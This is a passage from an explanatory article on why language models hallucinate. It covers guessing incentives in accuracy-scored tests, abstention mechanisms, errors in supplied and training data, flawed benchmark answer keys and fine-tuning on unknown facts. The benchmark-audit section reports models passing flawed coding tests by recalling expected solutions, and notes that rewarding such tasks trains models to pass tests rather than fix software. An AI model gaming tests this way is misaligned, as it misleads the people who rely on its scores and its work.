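| 120 kg | Varies | Varies | 150 kg | No passage gives a limit | The model guessed |
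| 330 kg | Always 330 kg | Varies | 150 kg | The supplier's record has the wrong unit | The supplied data are wrong |
| 170 kg | Mostly 170 kg | Varies | 150 kg | The record is accurate but describes another ladder | The system chose or read a source badly |
| 200 kg | Mostly 200 kg | Varies | 150 kg | An anonymous review contradicts the label | Someone may have manipulated the content |
| 140 kg | Always 140 kg | Always 140 kg | 150 kg | No passage gives 140 kg | The model learned an error or has a fixed wrong guess |

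The answers of 330, 170 and 200 kg produce almost the same results until somebody compares the passage with the label and checks who published the passage. Repeating the question would not show whether the error came from a careless supplier or a dishonest reviewer.

### Mixed causes

Sometimes two faults together produce an error. Suppose the supplier left the load limit blank and the assistant answered 120 kg. The answers vary, and removing the record makes no difference, so the tests point to a guess. Only the comparison with the label shows that the record should have contained a figure. Lamba and colleagues cite a similar case in which GPT-3 received incomplete clinical information and produced fluent but invented prescriptions.

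An incomplete record can also make the model's guesses consistent. If the record describes the ladder as light and suitable for occasional use but omits its load limit, the model may answer 120 kg every time. The entropy would then be zero even though no source gives that figure. The shop can detect this by searching the saved passages for the number.

The shop should test each repair separately to decide which to make. It first fills in the blank field and asks again. Then it empties the field again and tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues added such an instruction to their tests, the share of wrongly answered questions on which the models neither found the right answer nor expressed any doubt fell from 36% to 4%. If both repairs work for the ladder, the shop has reason to make both, because customers need the load limit and the supplier may leave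 another field blank.

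## Why models guess when they do not know

When the shop's assistant receives no record of the ladder, it could say that it doesn't have the load limit and refer the customer to the label. Instead it answers 120 kg. In a September 2025 preprint, revised for *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces a model that fills gaps with plausible text, and that later training doesn't fully correct this because the usual tests reward guessing. They prove the first claim mathematically for a simplified setting. The second is an argument about incentives and has less direct evidence. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

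### Writing statements and judging them

The proof compares two tasks, writing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements about birthdays. Half are true and come from the training texts, and half are plausible but false and picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The proof counts a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The result is

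error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures how poorly the model is calibrated.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at each kind of sorting mistake. Suppose the model classifies a false statement as valid. The |E| false statements together make up half the pile, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). But the model classifies a statement as valid only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will write this one with a probability more than twice its weight.

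A model may classify some true statements as invalid because it gives them too little probability. If these make up 10% of the training texts, about 10% of a calibrated model's output also consists of low-probability statements. Each true statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together the true ones can make up very little of that 10%, and the rest are false.

Both correction terms belong to this second case. |V|/|E| is the most that the true statements can take up, and it is small when there are many more false statements than true ones. When the model answers questions, the ratio is the number of valid answers to one question divided by the number of false ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 false answers and two valid ones (the right date and "I don't know"), so the term is about 0.5%.

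δ is the difference between two shares, the share of the training texts that lies above the probability threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Pretraining tends to make it small. If the model could fit its training texts better just by scaling those probabilities up or down, training would normally make that adjustment. With a misclassification rate of 10% and a δ of 1%, the model's error rate is at least 18.5%.

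Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Other errors arise because a model is badly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of language model that predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model can't tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". If it completes this sentence and the same sentence with "He" equally often, at least half of its answers will be wrong.

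### Facts that occur once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know a person's birthday only if it saw it in training. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every training text is correct.

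The number of facts that appear only once in the training texts matters even if the model remembers all of them, because it helps estimate how often people will ask about facts the model never saw. The method goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose the training texts contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that person's birthday. So if people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the texts mention them, about 20% of questions will concern a birthday the model has never seen.

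For those birthdays, the model has no information to distinguish the right date from the wrong ones. Because training never involved the right date, the proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement treats it as if it were drawn at random after training. No model can then sort the true and false statements better than chance. It misclassifies half of that 20%, and doubling the result gives 20% again.

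The full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With s = 20%, m = 364 and a billion examples, the bound is about 19%, less δ. With a million examples it is only about 8%, so the simple "20%" is an approximation for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to s, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for all calibrated models.

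The bound is less useful for the ladder because load limits cluster around a few round figures, and a ladder's size and type give some clue to its strength. If there are only ten plausible wrong limits, 2/m is 20% and cancels the whole effect. The model still has to guess if it never saw the limit, but it will guess right more often than it would with a birthday.

The minimum also does not account for errors from other causes. Models have often invented references, for example, even though the titles of books and articles usually appear many times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They also cite later experiments by other researchers that largely confirm the link between single occurrences, calibration and hallucination.

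Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training texts would not solve the problem. The theorem already allows for such examples. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the texts do, and it still guesses in the remaining cases.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain more often than its training texts do, and to some extent it does. But tests scored by accuracy favor guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention. A model that guesses "10 September" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

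Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that appear on influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, is scored from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", but a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave them the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA:

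| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy, o4-mini wins, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

Human preferences can also encourage guessing. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, based on their ratings, and use its scores to adjust the main model. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and the reward model learns that bias. The main model can then earn a higher score by sounding sure. Post-training can also weaken calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match its success rate. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues reproduces charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions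 after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

Accuracy scores reward guessing, but how much they shape real models is less certain. Neither paper compares a model developed to do well on accuracy tests with one developed under a different scoring rule. Developers can penalise errors in their own training without waiting for public leaderboards to change. The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience has fallen sharply since the test's launch, so some developers have evidently found ways to reduce guessing.

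### Putting a price on errors

Now suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

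The shop can decide how sure the assistant must be by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. If a wrong load limit does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, likely to be right.

Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that a test should state the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model has no basis for deciding whether 20% confidence is enough to answer or whether it needs 90%, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. With an open rubric, a good model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The researchers propose adding such rules to popular tests because developers give less attention to separate hallucination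 tests.

Stating the scoring rule reversed the accuracy ranking of the two OpenAI models. When told that only right answers would earn credit and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini left just 1.5% of the questions unanswered. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

### A trial with four models

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA. They wanted to see whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

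The results below are for the case without a stated rule. The shares of wrong answers are rounded and were calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

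The check prevented many errors, but every model lost accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Next, the questions included a scoring rule that gave half as much credit for abstaining as for a right answer, and none for an error. This rule rewards the same choices as a one-point penalty for errors, since under both, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Including the rule raised GPT-5's score, calculated with the one-point penalty, from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the check raised it to 0.30. The check also improved the other three models' scores.

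It even brought small gains when abstaining earned no credit, but only because the model then chose the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining. Those gains therefore come from a second attempt at the question and aren't evidence that abstaining improves accuracy.

The models also responded only partly to higher stakes, although they generally abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose. Without the check, all four scored below zero at rewards of 0.75 and 0.9 points when the results were converted to the equivalent penalties of 3 and 9 points. They would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. Telling the shop's assistant to be 91% sure may therefore not be enough.

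The trial supports the claim that open rubrics would reward a developer for using such a check. But because it didn't involve training any models, it can't show that models trained with those rubrics would hallucinate less. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing that by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

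### What happens inside a model

In 2025 a team at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku to find what determines whether it answers or abstains. They looked for features, patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous person or an unfamiliar name. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the team found "default" circuits that cause the model to decline to answer. When a question concerns something the model knows, other features suppress these circuits and it answers.

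For example, the model named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the features for known subjects, it named a seemingly random sport for Batkin. The mechanism can also fail without any interference if the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When the team asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not co-write. It declined the same request about a less famous researcher.

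A well-known ladder brand might have a similar effect on the shop's assistant, but nobody has tested this. The Anthropic team had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, so they probably explain only part of the behaviour.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten smaller open models. Just before writing its first token, a model scores every token it might write. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention. A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of this difference matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

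Some questions had no definite answer, some asked about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some required a document the researchers had removed. The difference in scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, averaging 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The share ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

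To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable switch to each component of the models and trained the switches to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. Only about 5% of the components in a typical model mattered. Those in the earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, while those in the later layers pushed it towards abstaining, but often too weakly to change the outcome. Even making the later components 1,000 times stronger barely reduced the number of unsupported answers.

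A small separate program read the activity of these components and decided whether the model should abstain. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own leaning, and it made 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. So these models contain useful information about when to abstain that they don't fully use. The finding may not apply to the ladder, because the ladder does have a load limit, which the model failed to learn. The shop also couldn't run such a program on a commercial model whose internal activity it can't see.

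### Errors despite knowing the facts

Models also give wrong answers when they have the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models from four companies to choose between the two. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in one version of the test. In many cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

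A second set of 500 questions dealt with everyday choices. One example in the paper is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The four models tested on the full set got 3.6% to 36.4% of the questions wrong. Hu and colleagues think that common associations, such as between short distances and walking, outweigh the detail that matters. They infer this from the models' answers and did not examine the models' internal activity. Their mathematical argument also makes the strong assumption that the rest of the question doesn't change which of the two candidates the model prefers.

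Penalties for wrong answers would do little to prevent such errors if the model is confident in them. In the shop, a model might have learned that a ladder's weight limit includes the user's tools and still compare the limit with body weight alone.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers have argued that hallucination can't be eliminated, including Kalai and Vempala themselves in their 2024 paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions it can look up or calculate, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

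The apparent contradiction arises because the proofs assume a calibrated model, meaning one that reproduces the probabilities of its training texts. "I don't know" rarely appears in those texts as a statement about someone's birthday, so a model that always gives that answer is badly calibrated in this sense. Its δ is close to 1, so the bound no longer implies any errors. The model's estimates of its own reliability could still be accurate.

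Other proofs don't depend on calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas on models that go beyond their training texts. For broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce all the valid ones. The database program is consistent with this result because it avoids errors by leaving out almost all valid statements.

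Models can also make errors because some problems are too hard to compute. No practical program can decipher every encrypted message without the key, so a model that always offers a solution will sometimes be wrong. Xu and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is among those that call hallucination inevitable, found that AI systems make errors on computationally hard problems. A model can avoid these errors too by abstaining.

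The reply assumes that an abstention counts as a valid answer and that the system can tell which questions it can answer. This is easy for a program that looks up answers in a database, since the database either contains a question or doesn't, though the program will repeat any errors in the database. A general assistant has to estimate its confidence and will sometimes misjudge it, as the scores below zero in the trial show.

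A model can avoid hallucinations entirely if it answers few enough questions. No proof or trial has yet shown that a model can answer as widely as today's assistants do and never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models" in OpenAI's announcement of the preprint.

### What abstaining costs

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure misses some questions it would have guessed correctly. When GPT-5-mini had to guess on nearly all the questions it had previously declined, its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points, but its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9 points. It got only about one in eleven of the extra questions right, so declining them was sensible unless a wrong answer would do almost no harm.

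The consistency check in the trial had a bigger drawback. It removed about 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's right answers for every 19 wrong ones it prevented, and about 7 of GPT-5's for every 30. Using the check with Gemini is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5, the threshold is about a quarter. For questions about load limits, the check would easily be worthwhile with either model. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one, so customers wait longer and the shop pays more.

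Systems can also abstain when the answer is available. In a test of 50 questions, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped hallucinating when told to abstain if they lacked evidence, but declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. That 10% is probably only one or two questions. The shop would need a much larger set of answerable questions to measure how often its own assistant declines questions it could answer.

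The retailer can limit the drawbacks of abstaining by setting different rules for different questions. A wrong answer about whether a ladder comes in red may lead to a return, so the assistant can answer even when its confidence is fairly low. It should abstain far more readily on questions about load limits. Instead of a bare "I don't know", the assistant can ask which ladder the customer means, or say that it has no load limit for this one and that the manufacturer prints it on the label.

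## How errors in supplied data become wrong answers

The shop's assistant gave the ladder's load limit as 330 kg because it accurately copied the supplier's incorrect record. A model that never guessed would have given the same answer. The damage from such an error depends on where it enters the system. A wrong record in a product feed affects answers about one ladder until someone corrects it, while an error in training text can persist through several generations of models.

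### Types of fault

| Fault | Example with the ladder | Usual path to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A worker marks "330 kg" as the right answer in a set of training examples | Post-training |
| Stale record | The feed gives the limit of an older version of the ladder | Feed or database |
| Lost unit | "330 lb" becomes "330", and the shop's software adds "kg" | Feed or database |
| Missing field | The load limit is blank, and the model guesses 120 kg | Feed or database, then a guess |
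| Merged entities | Two ladders share a name, and the software combines their records | Feed or database |
| Scanning or translation error | Software reads "150" on a scanned sheet as "750" | Pretraining, or a database built from scans |
| Annotator who uses a chatbot | A worker paid to look up the limit pastes in a chatbot's guess | Post-training |

An error can reach a model in more than one way. If the shop publishes an outdated record on its website, a crawler may collect the page, and the old limit then enters a future model's training data.

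### From a feed straight into a reply

Errors in a feed take the shortest path, because no training is involved, and every customer who asks gets the same wrong answer.

Units often disappear at import. Suppose the supplier's spreadsheet has a column headed "Max load (lb)" and the cell for this ladder contains 330. If the import program copies the cell but not the heading, nothing in the shop's database shows that the number is in pounds. The model then has to guess the unit, and it will probably choose kilograms if the shop lists everything else in kilograms.

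Errors from merged records are harder to spot. Suppose the supplier sells two ladders under the same name, one with a load limit of 150 kg and the other 170 kg. A program that matches records by name may treat them as one product and keep the price and height of the weaker ladder but the load limit of the stronger one. Most of the combined record is accurate, so someone who quickly compares it with the label could easily miss the wrong load limit. The model can't separate the two ladders either, because the program has discarded the product number that distinguished them.

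A stale record was once correct, so it's hard to tell from the record alone that it is out of date unless it carries a date. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that states a central bank's interest rate as 4.25% when the rate in the bank's latest data is 5.00%. They propose comparing the answer with current data, which works only if somebody keeps that data up to date.

Feed errors are easy to repair once someone finds them. When the shop corrects the record, the next customer gets the right limit, unless another part of the system has stored the old one.

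### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

An error in training text is much harder to remove. One example is the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which had appeared in 22 papers listed on Google Scholar by April 2025. Scanning electron microscopy is a common way to produce detailed images of very small things, but vegetative electron microscopy doesn't exist.

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes how the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came to light. In November 2022 a Russian chemist who writes under a pseudonym pointed it out in a paper that the publisher later retracted. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, found it in several others. He suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, in which "vegetative" is directly across from "electron microscopy". Software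 that read straight across the page would have joined them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase to two papers from the 1950s digitised in this way, and to an unrelated error. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in their English captions and abstracts, apparently because of a mistranslation, as the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

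Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a version of GPT-3.5, completions with the phrase were 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely alternative. The error also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

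The test is good evidence that these models learned the phrase, but it doesn't show which page they learned it from. It also doesn't show how often a model would recommend the technique to a student who asked how to photograph bacteria, because the test used text closely related to the original error.

Removing the phrase from future training data is also difficult, because a simple filter would delete every page that contains it, including articles that explain why it is wrong. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the phrase, telling Retraction Watch that it was an acceptable way to refer to electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", although the paper in question was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

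### Scanners that fill in what they cannot read

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns scanned pages into text. Older programs mainly recognise the shapes of characters. Some newer ones use a vision-language model, which takes in an image and writes out the text, using the surrounding words to resolve unclear letters. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of damaged Uruguayan documents, warns that this reliance on context can become a liability when a page is badly degraded. It also notes that many OCR tests consist mostly of clean, modern pages, so high scores may partly reflect how predictable the language is.

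Researchers usually measure OCR accuracy by character error rate, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the text, divided by the length of the correct text. In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025), Tesseract, a general-purpose OCR program, had an error rate of 21.6% on eighteenth-century Russian print, while a model trained on similar pages had a rate of 1.8%. A page with a fifth of its characters wrong is obviously unreliable, but a single wrong character is harder to notice and can still change an important fact. If the software misreads one digit on a 500-character product sheet and turns a load limit of 150 kg into 750 kg, the error rate is only 0.2%.

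*Reading or Guessing?* (2026) compares how well five vision-language models and two traditional programs transcribe old Greek and Arabic books. Neither kind of software was clearly more accurate overall, but the traditional program trained on similar books reproduced substantially more lines without error, while the vision-language models' mistakes were spread over more lines. For a table of load limits, the number of fully correct lines is a more useful measure than overall accuracy.

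Developers can search training text for scanning errors. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large public collection of training text, includes a small model that marks tokens that are probably OCR errors, without needing the original page. Such a tool should catch "l5O kg" more easily than "750 kg", which looks like ordinary text. "Vegetative electron microscopy" would also be hard to catch, since all three words are spelled correctly.

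### What a wrong answer key teaches

If an answer key used in post-training is wrong, training makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer. The training algorithm has no access to the facts the key is meant to record, so it can't distinguish a wrong key from a right one.

Mistakes in training data do more harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose 5% of the load limits in a training set are wrong. If they are random typing errors, some will be too high and others too low, and a model can still learn that ladders usually bear about 150 kg. If they all come from one supplier that labels pounds as kilograms, the model can learn that this supplier's ladders bear more than 300 kg. It may then give similar figures for ladders from that supplier that were not in the training set.

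In reinforcement learning, where the key decides which answers earn a reward, wrong keys can also interfere with attempts to discourage guessing. Take the rule for load limits, with 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 10 for a wrong one. Suppose a model knows every limit, but 10% of the keys are wrong in ways it can't predict. Its expected score for answering is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

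The model would score higher by abstaining every time, even though all its answers are true. Under this rule, abstaining scores higher than answering correctly whenever more than one answer key in eleven is wrong. Developers who penalise errors heavily therefore need unusually accurate answer keys.

When annotators let a chatbot do their work, checking whether their answers match can miss its errors. A company may give each question to three workers and accept an answer if they all agree, which catches most individual mistakes. But if all three ask the same chatbot and it consistently gives the wrong answer of 140 kg, they will all submit 140 kg. The company then treats that answer as verified and trains the new model on it.

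### Audits of well-known tests

Answer keys also determine test scores, which developers use to compare versions of a model and buyers use to choose one. These keys have long contained errors. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs central to progress in image recognition, had well-documented label errors for years, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Three audits published in 2026 found serious faults in much newer tests, even though experts had reviewed the questions.

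| Test | What the reviewers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | Errors in 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them | Flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks, filtered by software and then reviewed | About 30% broken, by OpenAI's estimate |

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The number rose after human checks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set.

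Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 hardest problems and removed 7. Digital Applied, a consultancy that sells evaluations of AI models, says scores then rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. It reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems rose from about 35% to 72.5%. Even if GPT-5.5 had lost no points through the removals and gained one for every correction, its score would have reached only about 69%, so chance or different test settings probably account for some of the rise. Still, errors in the answer key had evidently caused some correct answers to be marked wrong.

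SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair real software, using hidden tests to check each repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found 59.4% of the tasks faulty. That rate applies only to these difficult tasks, but it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, even if all the others are sound.

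In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for. This set had already been cleaned in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 original problems to select these 500.

Because the tasks and their solutions are public, models can also pass a flawed test by remembering the expected solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In its written reasoning for one of them, it referred to the software's release notes, which name a setting that the hidden test required. High scores on such tasks show exposure to the answer more than programming skill.

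OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review with AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while experienced engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were too lenient and passed incomplete repairs. The engineers chose leniency as the most common fault for 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so for 4.1%.

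The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3% by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that the tests failed to reject.

None of the three audits involved training a model on the faulty keys. But a developer who used such tasks for reinforcement learning would reward those incomplete repairs and penalise a sound repair for lacking an arbitrary function name. In these cases, the model would learn to pass the test rather than fix the software.

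### Correct facts that the model does not know

An accurate training set can still make a model less reliable. The shop might fine-tune a model on its catalogue by training it further on questions and answers about the products. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects a model's existing knowledge.

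The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 answers to each question from the model. If none was right, they classified the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size, all with correct answers but with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the fine-tuned model had to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

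The length of training mattered a great deal. The researchers either stopped when the model scored highest on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, or continued for 50 passes, by which time it reproduced every training answer.

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
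| A natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Unknown facts only | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model also became less accurate on questions it had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning. The version trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% on these questions when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect in a formula:

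accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half the set is unknown. Once the model has learned the known half, learning the unknown half as well should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy with this mixture did fall by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%, between early stopping and 50 passes.

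The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early prevented most of the damage. The damage also extended to kinds of question not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge didn't support.

Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" led the model to leave some questions unanswered. With the half-and-half mixture and early stopping, it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong ones fell from 57% to about 22%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

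Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model on short answers. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested the same idea on several open models, using fictional people so that they could control which facts each model had seen. They first taught a model the birth years, death years, universities and subjects of study of some of these people. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about these details, but for one kind of detail, such as subject of study, they used only questions about people the model had never encountered.

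Accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half, although the test covered only people the model had already learned about. Scores on real facts from Wikidata also fell. The damage depended less on the overall share of new facts than on whether a category contained some familiar ones. If every example in a category was new, even a small number did serious harm.

The researchers found a possible reason in the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Training on new facts weakened the influence of the person's name on the answer, so the models relied more on the words around it. Adding a small amount of familiar material near the end of training largely restored attention to the name and reduced the errors.

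Three training passes were enough to harm these models, whereas unknown facts did little harm to PaLM 2-S when training stopped after five to ten. The difference may come from the models, or from Dang and colleagues replacing whole categories at once. Either way, limiting training to a fixed number of passes isn't a safe rule.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), co-written by Gekhman, attributes the problem to interference between overlapping facts. It reduces the harm with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model saved early in training serves as a teacher for later versions.

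The risk found in these experiments applies to a catalogue of new ladders, because nearly every load limit in it would be new to the model. The shop would do better to keep the catalogue in a database and put the relevant record into the model's context. It could then also change a load limit without retraining the model.

### Would cleaner data cure hallucination?

Lamba and colleagues write that the quality of training data largely determines the accuracy of a model's output, and some errors clearly support this. No model would complete a sentence with "vegetative electron microscopy" if the phrase had never appeared in its training text, and the assistant would not have answered 330 kg if the supplier had entered the right unit. But the 330 kg answer isn't a hallucination, and cleaning the feed would not change the model's tendency to guess.

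The proof about facts that occur only once shows that models also guess when their training texts contain no errors. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues used only correct answers in their fine-tuning experiments, and the model still became less accurate. Their results also suggest that cleaning up a training set can achieve little, because removing all the unknown facts made almost no difference when they stopped training early.

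These studies can't show how many of a model's errors would disappear if its training text contained no falsehoods. Gekhman, Dang and their colleagues varied how familiar the facts were and kept them accurate, while Snoswell and colleagues tested finished models. To measure the effect, someone would have to train two models on texts that differ only in accuracy, which would be very expensive at the scale of current systems.

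The result would also depend on how the shop cleans the data. If it replaces the suspicious figure of 330 kg with 150 kg, customers get the right answer. If it only deletes the figure, leaving the field empty, the assistant may go back to guessing 120 kg.

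## Checking supplied data before using it

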